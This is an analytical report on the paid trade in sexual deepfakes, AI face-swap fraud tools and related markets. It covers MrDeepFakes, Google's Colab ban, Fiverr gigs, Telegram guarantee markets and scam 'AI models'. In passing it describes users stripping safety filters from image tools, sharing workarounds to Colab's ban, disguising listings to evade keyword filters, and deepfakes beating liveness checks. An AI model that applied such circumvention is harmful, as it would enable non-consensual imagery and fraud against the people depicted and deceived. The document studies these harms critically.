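Operators also had experience and a good graphics card. Half of all the threads about sexual deepfake videos were about problems with the software, which suggests that the guides alone didn't help people much. Some members couldn't afford to buy a good graphics card, or even to run one.

Paying was reasonable for someone who wanted one video. If a suitable second-hand graphics card cost $350, the same money would buy four commissions at the average price, and someone who bought the card would still need weeks of practice. Most requesters posted only once, and only four of the 263 expressed interest in learning to make deepfakes themselves.

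By 2023, newer free tools could swap a face using very few pictures, sometimes just one. Han and colleagues place these tools with the apps at the cheap end of the market, while operators still got the jobs that the tools handled badly, such as faces in profile or partly covered. Some of the tools had filters against sexual content, but skilled members removed the filters and shared the modified tools.

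The data are from late 2023, and the division between the two kinds of work has probably changed since. Cui and colleagues found that most of the videos on 4chan were made with newer open-weight video models, and requesters there typically supply a single photograph. An operator's image collection and weeks of training matter less if a model can animate one picture. The findings about trust and reputation should hold up better than the prices, because a requester who can't judge quality in advance has that problem whatever software the operator uses.

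### Google's ban on training deepfakes

In 2022 Google banned deepfake training on Colab, one of the operators' main sources of computing power. Colab lets people run code on Google's graphics processors through a web browser, partly for free. This was useful because, as The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab* explains, a convincing model quickly needs more memory than an ordinary graphics card has. Members of MrDeepFakes linked to Colab 92 times, compared with 26 times for the next most popular cloud service. One member wrote in 2019 that Colab did in an hour what took a day on their own computer.

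In May 2022 Google prohibited deepfake training on Colab. According to TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes*, Google did not announce the change, and a DeepFaceLab developer discovered it from a warning message. TechRadar suspected that Google's motive was more practical than ethical.

The ban was a small natural experiment, because it made free computing harder to get while the open software stayed available and demand stayed the same. Over the next month, members began to report that Google was cutting off their sessions. Some found and shared ways around the ban, and others asked that these be shared only in private messages so that Google wouldn't learn of them. Members also discussed buying their own graphics cards or renting from other companies, where they would pay more and find less help from other members. In July 2024, some still reported using Colab for deepfakes,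 while others got errors.

Han and colleagues conclude that changes like this don't end the abuse but do make deepfakes significantly harder or more expensive to make, perhaps enough to turn away people with less money or skill. That is plausible, but they call the evidence anecdotal, and it consists of forum complaints. Nobody counted how many people were making deepfakes before and after the ban. Requests and uploads both grew strongly over the whole period, so any effect was too small to reverse the trend.

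The ban also took away the cheapest way to start for beginners who relied on Colab, but it didn't affect operators with a good graphics card at home. Those beginners could then give up or pay an operator. The ban may therefore have sent established operators a few customers while keeping out some new competitors, though the forum posts can't show whether that happened.

### The closure and where people went

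In early May 2025, a notice replaced the site's videos and forum. According to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), it said that a "critical service provider has terminated service permanently" and that data loss had made it impossible to continue. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that nobody outside the site knew which provider had left or why. The US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, and the provider may have been reacting to it, but no one has confirmed this.

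The closure erased the badges, reviews and public portfolios. Operators kept their skills and hardware, and many had already given customers a Telegram or Discord username. Established operators could keep working for existing customers, but new requesters had lost the easiest place to find an operator.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other sites: 4chan and two large pornography forums that they don't name. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025. Traffic to a whole site might have risen for other reasons, so they used each site's sections for other kinds of pornography to estimate how many deepfake posts it would have had without the law and the closure.

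The technique is called synthetic control. Let Yₜ be the number of posts in the deepfake section in week t, and X₁ₜ, X₂ₜ and so on the numbers in the other sections. The researchers choose weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, so that the weighted average follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. The estimated effect in each later week is

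gapₜ = Yₜ − (w₁X₁ₜ + w₂X₂ₜ + …)

Suppose the deepfake section had 200 posts a week and two other sections had 100 and 300. Weighting those two sections by one half each gives 200. If they later rise to 120 and 320, the formula predicts 220 deepfake posts. If the deepfake section then has 300 posts, the gap is 80.

On the first unnamed site, the deepfake section averaged 737 more posts a week than predicted, a large gap for a section that averaged about 1,450 a week over the year. It also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than predicted. On the second site, posts tagged "AI-generated" exceeded the prediction by 103 a week, but posts tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities" showed no clear change. 4chan's Adult Requests board had about 3,300 more posts a week than predicted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts from that board and found that 86.1% asked for sexual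 deepfakes, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

To see whether gaps like these could arise by chance, they repeated the calculation for every other section, as if each had been the one affected. The deepfake section on the first site stood out more than any other, which would happen by chance about once in 27 times. 4chan had only ten sections to compare, so even the most extreme result could occur by chance one time in ten.

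The study gives good reason to doubt that the law and the closure reduced the sharing of deepfakes in the following months. It is weaker evidence that MrDeepFakes users moved to these sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro didn't follow individual users, and they can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the law. On the first site, the rise began in March, weeks before either event. 4chan had also just come back from an eleven-day outage. Any better image or video model released that spring would have increased deepfake posts without affecting the other kinds of pornography. The method would have counted that increase as part of the gap.

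They also measured posts and free requests rather than paid commissions. Nobody has published a count of where the paying customers went. Some operators may have moved to freelance sites such as Fiverr, and others to private chats. On 4chan, the usual reward is admiration rather than money. Oehmig (2026), in *High risk, small platforms*, analysed 7,616 posts from winter 2025–26 and found requesters offering "praise and adoration" for images. Hundreds of the posts mentioned Kik, Discord or other chat services, where outsiders can't see what people arrange.

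The wider deepfake business survived the closure of MrDeepFakes. In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized the domains of 12 sites selling deepfakes of about 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) covers a study by Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale, who found 88 sites hosting such imagery in early 2026, 38 of them devoted to it. Both that article and Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, report that these sites relied heavily on well-known companies for services such as hosting and email. Losing one provider closed MrDeepFakes, so those companies could probably close some of the other sites, at least until the owners found replacements.

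4chan abruptly closed its Adult Requests board in May 2026. Over the following months, Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* recorded growing discussion of image models on the site's Technology board. Much of it was harmless, but threads with guides to running the models regularly attracted people who wanted to make sexual deepfakes. Some of them had probably posted requests on the closed board and were now learning to make deepfakes themselves.

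## Sexual deepfake services on Fiverr

Some sellers of sexual deepfakes advertise on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance services such as logo design, marketing and computer programming. Fiverr had 3.1 million active buyers at the end of 2025, according to its annual results. The site bans sexual content and deepfakes, but Dawoud and colleagues found hundreds of gigs offering AI-made sexual imagery. It is much harder to tell how many of the sellers would depict a real person.

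### What a freelance site provides

On MrDeepFakes, operators attracted customers with badges and free videos, then arranged payment in private messages. Fiverr gives every seller a public page, a place in the search results, card payments, customer reviews and a way to settle disputes. When someone views a gig, it also recommends similar ones. A requester can find an operator by typing a few words into a search box, without having to find an obscure forum or learn to use Bitcoin.

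Buyers lose some of this protection when they order something the site prohibits. Fiverr's *Our Community Standards* bars buyers from requesting nude images and sellers from offering them, and the company can permanently suspend both. A buyer who complains about a bad sexual deepfake therefore has to show Fiverr evidence of their own violation. Reviews probably help buyers more than complaints do, since a buyer can praise a seller's speed without mentioning what the image showed.

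Operators who sell on Fiverr give up money and some privacy. Fiverr took 27.7% of the spending on its marketplace in 2025. According to Fiverr's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Overview*, sellers who count as traders must complete a verification process before customers in the European Union can see them. An operator could avoid the fee by meeting customers on Fiverr and taking payment elsewhere. Fiverr forbids this, but outsiders can't see private messages, so they can't tell how often it happens.

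This trade seems to have been rare on Fiverr a few years earlier. *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes* (Volkert and Ajder, 2020) looked at hundreds of marketplaces, forums and chat rooms. Most of the deepfake sellers it found on sites such as Fiverr said they wouldn't make pornography. Sellers of sexual deepfakes advertised on message boards, Telegram and the forums of deepfake pornography sites.

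### How the researchers found the gigs

Dawoud and colleagues drew up 21 search phrases, from "AI NSFW" ("not safe for work", or sexual) to euphemisms such as "spicy AI content". They also looked for similar terms in the lists of pages that Fiverr publishes for search engines, and followed links to related gigs. They found 810 candidate gigs in November 2025. For comparison, they collected 1,028 gigs from four ordinary categories: AI artists, AI avatar design, AI image editing and logo design.

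Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, then read the text of all 1,838 gigs and recorded whether each service was sexual, which tools the seller named and what the customer had to supply. It classed 593 of the 810 candidates as sexual. The researchers discarded the other 217, some of which used words like "NSFW" only in a disclaimer. The model also classed 32 gigs (3.1%) in the ordinary categories as sexual. More than half of those were in avatar design, and none were in logo design.

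The researchers found 593 gigs, but Fiverr may have had many more. The model used a fairly loose definition that counted words such as "sexy" or "OnlyFans" as evidence, so some of the gigs may be tamer than the label suggests.

A researcher checked the model's work on a sample of 100 sexual and 100 non-sexual gigs, looking at the pictures as well as the text. Every gig that the model had called sexual really was, by the same definition. But the model missed others, mainly because some sellers put the sexual material only in their sample pictures or used coded language. The paper puts its recall at 71.4%, where

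recall = sexual gigs found / (sexual gigs found + sexual gigs missed)

The paper also sorts 57 missed gigs by how they escaped detection, but 57 misses don't match a recall of 71.4%. If the 100 sexual gigs were the ones the model labelled sexual, that recall means it missed 40 others, and 57 misses would have lowered recall to 64%. If they were the ones the researcher judged sexual, the model missed about 29 of them, and 57 misses would have lowered recall to 43%.

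The error matters most for the comparison with the rest of Fiverr. If the model missed 40, 40 of the 100 gigs it labeled non-sexual were sexual. The paper doesn't report whether those came from the discarded candidates or the ordinary categories. If many came from the ordinary categories, the true share of sexual gigs there could be well above 3.1%. The error doesn't undermine the finding that Fiverr hosted hundreds of sexual gigs, because missed gigs would only add to the total.

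### Real people and invented ones

The study's most striking percentages come from the form that the model filled in, so their meaning depends on what the form asked.

| Finding | Share of the 593 gigs | What the model looked for |
|---|---|---|
| "Deepfake-enabling" | 82.8% | An offer of face swaps, reference photos or "identity manipulation" |
| Against Fiverr's rules | 87.6% | A likely breach of Instagram's or TikTok's policies |
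| Custom model training | 20.7% | An offer to train a model or LoRA for the customer |
| Reference photos | 1.4% | A requirement that the customer supply photos |

The "deepfake-enabling" label is broad. *AI-Generated NSFW Services Are Entering Mainstream Marketplaces* (Dawoud, 2026) gives "face-swapping or photorealistic imagery" as examples, and almost any seller of realistic pictures offers photorealistic imagery. Many of these sellers seem to be selling pictures of invented women. Of the gigs, 54.2% mentioned OnlyFans and 24.1% mentioned Fanvue, both of which let people charge subscribers for sexual content. A typical customer may want an "AI influencer" who looks the same in every picture, to advertise on Instagram and sell on OnlyFans. These pictures could deceive subscribers, but they aren't sexual deepfakes if the woman doesn't exist.

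The 1.4% figure, about eight gigs, probably underestimates how many sellers would depict a real person. The form recorded whether the seller required photos, but the $15 listing described earlier makes the photo optional. Around 123 gigs offered custom training, which works equally well for a real face or an invented one. The share of sellers who would make a sexual deepfake is probably between 1.4% and 82.8%, and the published data can't narrow that range much. Narrowing it further would require asking the sellers, and the researchers didn't contact any of them.

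Some customers may be the people in the photos they supply. Dawoud and colleagues point out that an adult performer might hire someone to make pictures that the performer can't easily produce. But as on Civitai, an operator has no reliable way to check whether a customer is the person in the photos.

The figure for gigs that broke the rules, by contrast, is too low. It should be close to 100%, because Fiverr bans all sexual content, whether real or made with AI, so every gig that really is sexual breaks its rules. The researchers make the same point when they define their categories. The figure is lower probably because the form asked about other companies' policies.

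### The tools that operators name

Sellers often list their software to impress customers, which gives researchers direct evidence of which tools sellers prefer. Stable Diffusion appeared in 24.3% of the sexual gigs, and ComfyUI, a free program for running open-weight models in a series of steps, appeared in 12.6%. Midjourney appeared in only 4.2%, and DALL-E, OpenAI's hosted image model, in 0.5%. Dawoud and colleagues conclude that sellers choose tools they can run themselves.

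Ordinary AI artists on Fiverr named Stable Diffusion almost as often as the sellers of sexual pictures did, in 21.1% of gigs, but 47.4% of them named Midjourney. Midjourney prohibits sexual pictures, so people selling them seem to be unwilling or unable to use it, rather than unusually keen on Stable Diffusion.

Operators probably care less about whether a model is open than about whether it will make the image they want. Runway, a hosted service best known for video, appeared in 12.4% of the sexual gigs, about as many as ComfyUI. Sellers may use it only for the harmless part of an order, or they may have found that it allows enough sexual content. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) notes that Telegram groups have also formed to make non-consensual sexual images with Grok, another hosted model.

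The published figures also leave out most tool mentions. The sexual gigs listed an average of 1.94 tools each, or 194 mentions per 100 gigs, but Stable Diffusion, ComfyUI, Runway, Midjourney, DALL-E and Photoshop together account for only 56 of those. The rest could be open-weight models, hosted models or ordinary editing software.

Even so, the listings match what Cui and colleagues found on 4chan by analysing the pictures and videos. The two studies have different weaknesses, since a seller can advertise one tool and use another, and an automated detector can misidentify a model. Together they are good evidence that people who make sexual images to order mostly rely on open-weight models. They don't show what operators use for other harmful work, such as writing malware, where hosted models may be much better than anything an operator can run at home.

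### Few sales and a few high earners

About 264 of the sexual gigs (44.5%) had made at least one sale, compared with 79.7% of AI artist gigs and 83.2% of logo design gigs, though many of the sexual gigs were newer and had had less time to attract customers. Typical starting prices were similar across the AI categories, at $10 to $25. The most expensive sexual package cost $600 and included services such as custom LoRA training.

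Fiverr doesn't publish sellers' earnings, so the researchers estimated them:

estimated revenue = (reviews + orders in progress) × price of the cheapest package

A $15 gig with three reviews and one order in progress would have an estimated revenue of $60. The estimate leaves out customers who didn't write a review and counts expensive orders as cheap ones. The researchers also noticed that several sellers had previously offered completely different services and may have kept reviews from that work, which would make their estimates too high. Many gigs offered both sexual and ordinary pictures, and the estimate includes revenue from both.

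Among sellers with at least one sale, median estimated earnings were $60, the mean was $575, and the highest estimate was $33,660. The top tenth of sellers earned 60.7% of the total, and the Gini coefficient was 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 in the ordinary categories. These two measures of inequality are hard to reconcile, because the coefficient could be that high only if the next tenth of sellers earned nearly all the rest. One of the figures may be wrong, but the gap between the mean and the median also suggests that a few sellers earned most of the money.

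The top tenth is only about 26 sellers. Fiverr could eliminate more than half of the estimated revenue by closing their accounts, but requesters might hardly notice, because about 329 gigs had no sales and their sellers were presumably available. Requesters would have to risk hiring someone without reviews, but at these prices many probably would.

The gigs brought in an estimated total of about $152,000 over their lifetime. At Fiverr's 2025 rate, its share would be roughly $42,000, while its marketplace brought in $71.5 million in the last quarter of 2025. The company has almost no financial reason to tolerate this trade, but the trade's small size also makes it easy to overlook.

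### Whether MrDeepFakes sellers moved to Fiverr

Dawoud and colleagues found that 74.9% of the sellers of sexual deepfakes had joined Fiverr in 2025, compared with 28.0% of sellers in the ordinary categories. They interpret this as rapid growth. It could also mean that Fiverr kept removing such sellers, leaving few who had joined earlier.

Suppose the same number of sexual sellers had joined every month for years, and Fiverr had removed a fraction r of them each month. By the end of November, the share who had joined since January would be

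1 − (1 − r)¹¹

If r is 12%, this comes to about 75%, so a market that wasn't growing could produce the same figure. Nobody outside Fiverr knows the removal rate, and it can't be worked out from a single snapshot. Sellers who came back under new accounts after a ban would also count as new, but established freelancers who started selling sexual images in 2025 would not. Volkert and Ajder's findings suggest that the trade grew at some point after early 2020, but not necessarily in 2025.

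The number of new sellers rose most sharply in July, August and November. The researchers suggest that the closure of MrDeepFakes that May may have been the cause. An existing freelance site would have been a convenient replacement. But they didn't match usernames, sample videos or customers between the two sites, so the main evidence is the timing, and the two-month gap between the closure and the first sharp rise weakens it.

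The products don't match well either. Requesters on MrDeepFakes mostly wanted fairly expensive videos of named celebrities, while many sellers on Fiverr offered cheap pictures to people who wanted to run subscription accounts. The ordinary avatar design category also had many newcomers, 40.2% of whom had joined in 2025, and the closure of a deepfake forum can hardly explain that. Better image models and a fashion for AI influencers could explain the rise in both categories.

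Operators who wanted to continue their old business had more obvious places to go, such as 4chan, the large pornography forums and the dedicated deepfake sites that were still running. Some may well have opened accounts on Fiverr, but they are unlikely to make up most of the sellers in this study. A count from before May 2025 would have made this much easier to test.

### What Fiverr did about it

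Before publishing, the researchers gave Fiverr their findings and a list of gigs that appeared to break its rules. They don't report whether Fiverr replied or removed any gigs. Fiverr's *Impact Report 2025* restates the bans on adult content and deepfakes and mentions a committee that meets when needed to discuss problems such as AI-generated content. Its section on marketplace integrity doesn't discuss the study or give the number of sexual gigs the company removed.

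Fiverr's written rules have become more detailed. The *Community Standards* that the researchers relied on banned deepfakes and "AI-generated imposters" made for sexual purposes. By September 2026, Fiverr also prohibited synthetic images of identifiable people "without appropriate authorization" and warned sellers not to disguise banned services under misleading titles. Its list of prohibited services doesn't explain how sellers should check for authorisation. No evidence links the new wording to the study.

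Fiverr's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report 2024*, which covers the European Union from mid-February to December of that year, counts 44,086 gigs rejected for offering prohibited services and 78,376 user notices about "inappropriate" gigs. The report has no separate figure for sexual content or deepfakes, so the rejected gigs could have offered anything from fake reviews to hacking.

Fiverr's automated checks include a search for suspicious keywords. Dawoud and colleagues tested a list of explicit words and found that it matched only 34.2% of the sexual gigs, so sellers can easily avoid a simple filter. Some sellers didn't try to avoid one. The $15 listing has "nsfw" in its title, and a moderator could have found it by searching for that word, which is on the researchers' list.

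The researchers recommend stricter checks on gigs that appear for such searches, and requiring proof of consent before a seller trains a model on someone's photos. Requiring consent would do more to protect real people and would still allow work on invented characters. Dawoud also suggests asking payment processors to pressure Fiverr, a tactic that worked quickly on Civitai. Fiverr may be harder to pressure this way, since sexual gigs are a tiny part of what it sells and a processor would be reluctant to cut off the rest.

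### Other freelance sites

Nobody has published a comparable count for another freelance site, and the available examples are mostly job adverts. In Freelancehunt's *AI creator. Development of AI models and a promotional video*, a buyer asked for someone to invent a character and train a LoRA of it, with experience in sexual content, face swapping and several open-weight models. Freelancehunt's *Deep fake specialist* doesn't mention sexual content. One freelancer bid $109 to make the video in three days, and another bid $684 to make it in fourteen. PromptHero's *Upwork is hiring a AI Image and Video Generation Specialist* reproduces an older advert from a company that wanted realistic "digital models" for the adult industry.

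Upwork, a large competitor of Fiverr, now uses language models to screen every new job post. Upwork (2026) reports that in 2025 an improved version of this screening caught nearly 40,000 rule-breaking posts that the company's other checks had missed. Upwork's published categories don't show whether any of these posts involved sexual deepfakes.

None of the job adverts is for sexual images of a particular real person. Someone who wanted such images would have good reason to keep the public advert vague and send photographs of the person privately after choosing a freelancer.

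## Telegram channels and escrow markets for fraud

Buyers on Fiverr can't easily complain about an order that breaks the rules, but criminals run markets on the messaging app Telegram that protect such deals. Most of the customers run online scams. They come for stolen data and money laundering, and some also buy deepfakes. These markets show that people commission AI fakes for purposes other than sex, though much of what the vendors sell is software.

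### How a guarantee market works

Analysts call escrow markets on Telegram "guarantee" markets. Vendors advertise in a market's channels, and buyers pay the market's administrators instead of the vendor. The security company Flare explains that the administrators hold the money in escrow, release it when the buyer confirms delivery, and rule on disputes. They make money from transaction fees and by selling advertising space.

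Vendors also put down a deposit. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary by Tom Robinson of the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic, explains that the administrators can use it to compensate customers who don't get what they paid for. If a vendor who has deposited $10,000 cheats a customer out of $500, the administrators can repay the customer from the deposit, and they would probably expel the vendor too.

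Vendors on escrow markets can gain trust on their first day by paying a deposit, whereas operators on MrDeepFakes earned it slowly through badges and reviews. If a market closes, its vendors can pay a new deposit on another, which may be part of the reason these markets recover so quickly.

Customers pay in USDT, a digital token whose value the company Tether keeps at one dollar. The payments appear on a public ledger under addresses instead of names. Analysts who work out which addresses belong to a market can add up its income, but they usually can't tell what a given payment was for.

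IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026) covers research by the security firm Recorded Future on Tajin Group, which sells phishing, card theft and money laundering services. The markets require vendors to use only one market at a time, and Tajin stopped selling on the Dabai market before it opened on Xinbi around May 2026. Tajin had also bought and sold at least 100 Telegram usernames, which makes it hard to track.

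### Huione Guarantee

The largest of these markets, Huione Guarantee, opened in 2021. It belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, and changed its name to Haowang Guarantee in October 2024. Some of its vendors sold tasers and electrified shackles, which scam compound operators use to control their workers. Robinson estimates that these operators hold 300,000 trafficked people and force them to defraud strangers online. Huione described itself as an e-commerce platform that did not "participate in nor understand the specific business of the customer".

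That quotation comes from FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), the rule by which the US Treasury's financial crime unit cut the group off from American banks. FinCEN found that Huione Group as a whole had received at least $4 billion in illicit proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025. About $300 million of that came from scams FinCEN could specifically identify.

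Estimates of the market's total trade are much higher. Elliptic puts it at at least $31 billion over the market's lifetime. Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis firm, had already counted at least $49 billion by mid-2024. The two firms may have disagreed about which addresses belonged to the market. FinCEN counted only money it had linked to crime.

These totals provide little information about deepfakes. FinCEN's findings don't mention them, and the analysts' figures combine everything from laundered money to SIM cards. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) provides slightly more relevant evidence, reporting that mentions of deepfake content aimed at criminal groups in Southeast Asia rose by more than 600% across the online platforms it monitored in the first half of 2024. But this figure counts mentions rather than sales, and one vendor can post the same advert hundreds of times.

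### What deepfake vendors sell

Some vendors sell software that the buyer has to run. Recorded Future's *How Huione Marketplace Is Reshaping Global Fraud* describes adverts on Huione for tools that change a person's voice or face. At least one seller recommended particular graphics cards, which suggests that buyers were expected to run the software themselves.

The best-known product is Haotian AI, which replaces a person's face during a live video call. A 404 Media reporter obtained a copy for *‘HELLO BOSS’*, published in May 2026, and saw their own face on someone else during a Microsoft Teams call. The software ran on a gaming laptop, and the illusion held when the other person pinched his cheek and covered his nose. Hong Kong police once advised people to ask suspicious callers to wave a hand in front of their faces, according to Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*, but that test now looks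 unreliable.

chatainews' *Haotian AI* (2026) quotes 404 Media's main findings. The software has brought in more than $4 million, and its makers probably based it on open-source face-swap tools, so customers are really paying for the technical support. Four million dollars is a good income for a small company but tiny beside Huione's trade. Even if every sale had gone through Huione, it would have made up about one dollar in 8,000.

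Haotian's customers make their own deepfakes, so they aren't commissioning them. The arrangement is still close to commissioning, because scammers who can't install the software are paying for help from someone who can. Whether a scammer hired an operator or used a support desk makes little difference to the person on the other end of the call.

The evidence on fraud comes closest to showing that sellers use open-weight models in 404 Media's report that Haotian is "likely" based on free face-swap programs, which generally rely on such models. The reports on cloned voices and forged identity images don't identify the models, and some of the sellers may use hosted ones.

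Haotian also offers a self-service tool. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot* (2025) describes a Telegram bot that swaps faces in still pictures for free and had over 21,000 members in July 2025.

### Hiring a person for the call

Scam bosses also hire people to appear on camera. In a common fraud called pig butchering, the scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text message before suggesting a fake investment. The victim may ask for a video call, but the person writing the messages may be an exhausted, frightened trafficked worker who looks nothing like the photographs the victim has seen.

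Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* explains that the bosses then bring in an "AI model", a real person who talks to the victim while deepfake software adjusts the model's face to match the pictures. One applicant, a 24-year-old from Uzbekistan who called herself Angel, claimed to speak four languages and have a year's experience. She asked for $7,000 a month, but it isn't known whether anyone paid her that much.

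This is commissioning, because the boss pays someone to produce the deception live. But the skill for sale differs from that of an operator on Civitai or 4chan. Angel advertised her languages and experience, and may have known nothing about image models. Software has made the technical part easy enough that scammers now pay for charm, which is harder to automate in a live conversation.

Frank on Fraud's *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job* describes a case in which scammers seem to have paid someone else for this work. The blog's author was looking through a Telegram recruitment channel, where hundreds of people had posted videos of themselves in the hope of working as AI models, and recognised one woman. Scammers had used her two months earlier to try to defraud the author's mother.

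The identification is the author's own, not a finding by police or a court. Recognising a face is also weak evidence in a business that swaps faces, since the scammers could have used her pictures without hiring her. The channel itself is better evidence, because hundreds of people wouldn't keep advertising themselves for this work if nobody ever got it.

### Getting past identity checks

Criminals also use deepfakes to open accounts under false names. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often ask new customers for an identity document and a short video meant to show that a live person is present. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that getting past these checks with a deepfake costs about $20 and takes about 30 minutes, and that deepfakes defeat standard liveness checks 58% of the time. If each attempt costs $20 and succeeds independently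 at that rate, the average cost per success is $20/0.58, or about $34.

It is unclear from the article's summary whether the $20 is the price of a finished fake made to order or a criminal's cost of making one. Only the first would be commissioning. Xinbi's vendors have also sold fake identity documents, according to *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026), by the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs. A forged document is a finished output, but making one doesn't require AI, and TRM lists the documents separately from AI deepfake tools.

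| Service | What the buyer gets | Commissioning? | Price or income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haotian AI | Software for live calls, with technical support | No | Over $4 million in total income |
| Voice and face changers on Huione | Software, apparently for the buyer's own computer | No | Not reported |
| Haotian's Telegram bot | Self-service face swaps in still pictures | No | Free |
| "AI models" | A person who appears on live calls | Yes | One applicant asked $7,000 a month |
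| Deepfakes for identity checks | Possibly a finished output | Unclear | About $20 |
| Fake identity documents | A finished output | Yes, if made to order | Not reported |

### Whether deepfakes make scams more profitable

Chainalysis has tried to measure what scammers gain from AI by following their payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that scam operations with payment links to AI vendors took $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 taken by each of the others.

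The comparison shows that successful scammers buy from these vendors, but it doesn't show that the purchases made them successful. A large compound has more money to spend on software than three people in a flat, and it would have stolen more anyway. A payment to an AI vendor also doesn't show whether the scammer bought a program, an image or something else.

The Next Web also reports, from the same research, that operations linked to AI had nine times the activity of the others. If activity means the number of payments, their average payment was only about half as large. That would fit an operation that uses AI to reach more people rather than to take more from each one with a convincing deepfake video call. This is a guess, but if it is right, cheap automated text may matter more to scammers' income than deepfakes do.

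### The shutdowns of 2025 and 2026

FinCEN proposed its measures against Huione Group in early May 2025. Soon after, Telegram banned thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels, along with those of its competitor Xinbi. Huione announced that the market would close.

After Telegram banned Huione, its vendors moved immediately to Tudou Guarantee, another Telegram market, in which Huione owned a 30% stake. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports Elliptic's finding that payments into Huione fell almost to zero, while those into Tudou rose to match Huione's old volume. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* found former Huione vendors on Tudou using the same wallet infrastructure as before. TRM estimates that volumes settled about 10% higher than before the ban.

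The two firms' figures for Huione itself conflict. TRM first reported that Huione was still taking in about $30 million a day, half its 2024 peak, but wrote in 2026 that its volume had fallen by nearly 100%. The earlier figure may have included payments that belonged to Tudou. In either case, the ban hardly reduced the trade, which moved elsewhere.

Xinbi opened new channels, and its daily income nearly doubled between May and December 2025. When asked about this, Telegram said it no longer banned guarantee markets, arguing that they helped Chinese users get around controls on moving money abroad. Schneier on Security's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* (2026) cites Elliptic's estimate that Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month by January 2026, making the business bigger than ever.

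Pressure from Chinese police had more effect. Tudou closed in early 2026, and in April Huione Group's chairman, Li Xiong, was extradited to China. Robinson later estimated Xinbi's trade at $35 million a day, or a little over $1 billion a month. If that and the January estimate are both right, the two leading markets had lost almost half their combined volume. Some of that trade may have moved to smaller competitors such as Dabai, since Robinson counts dozens of similar markets.

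The United States imposed sanctions on Xinbi on 9 September 2026, six months after Britain did. Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, reports that the authorities also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets and obtained a warrant for the market's Telegram channels, where more than 4,600 vendors had been trading the week before. Telegram banned Xinbi the same day. The seized money equalled only about a day and a half of Xinbi's trade, so losing the channels probably hurt the market more.

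Xinbi had prepared for this by launching its own payment app and, from around June 2025, moving vendors to SafeW, an encrypted messaging app, according to US Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026). The sanctions also cover the companies that developed the two apps. After Tether froze its funds, Xinbi told users it would switch to another digital token that is harder to seize. Robinson expects Xinbi to try to relaunch but thinks the sanctions will make that very difficult.

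The volumes cover whole markets, so they can't show whether deepfake vendors lost business. Haotian evidently kept operating after the first ban, because it launched its free bot on Telegram two months later. A company with its own customers and support staff may not need a guarantee market as much as an unknown vendor does.

### Private channels for sexual images

Telegram also has private rooms where users share sexual deepfakes of people they know. Outsiders can't count this activity the way they can count payments on a public ledger, and much of it becomes known only when victims or police find it.

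In August 2024, journalists and victims in South Korea exposed networks of Telegram rooms for sexual deepfakes, many of them organised around particular schools and universities. South Korean police recorded 1,202 cases of sexual deepfake crime that year, compared with 180 in 2023. They arrested 682 suspects, including 548 teenagers. Some of the increase in cases must have come from victims who checked the rooms after seeing the news, or who now expected the police to take them seriously.

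The police figures combine paid orders with free exchanges and pictures that suspects made with self-service bots, so they can't be used to count the people who commissioned a deepfake. But they show how much researchers can miss if they rely on posts from open forums.

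## Hired hacking and made-to-order malware

Long before generative AI, people could pay someone to break into an email account or take a website offline. A beginner might learn something about hacking from a chatbot, but if they could already hire a hacker for a few hundred dollars, the chatbot may not make many new attacks possible.

### The trade before generative AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, trace how cybercrime became a service industry. In the 1980s a few skilled enthusiasts wrote their own tools and used them to get into corporate and government networks. Beginners joined them in the 1990s and used the tools without fully understanding them. Once the tools went on sale, other people made money by helping customers set them up. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the result, a model researchers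 call cybercrime-as-a-service.

Sellers of hacking services specialise. One group breaks into computer systems and sells the access, while another rents out a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Some sellers offer self-service tools, such as "booters", which customers pay to use to flood a website with traffic and take it offline. Others carry out a particular job for the customer, such as getting into one person's email.

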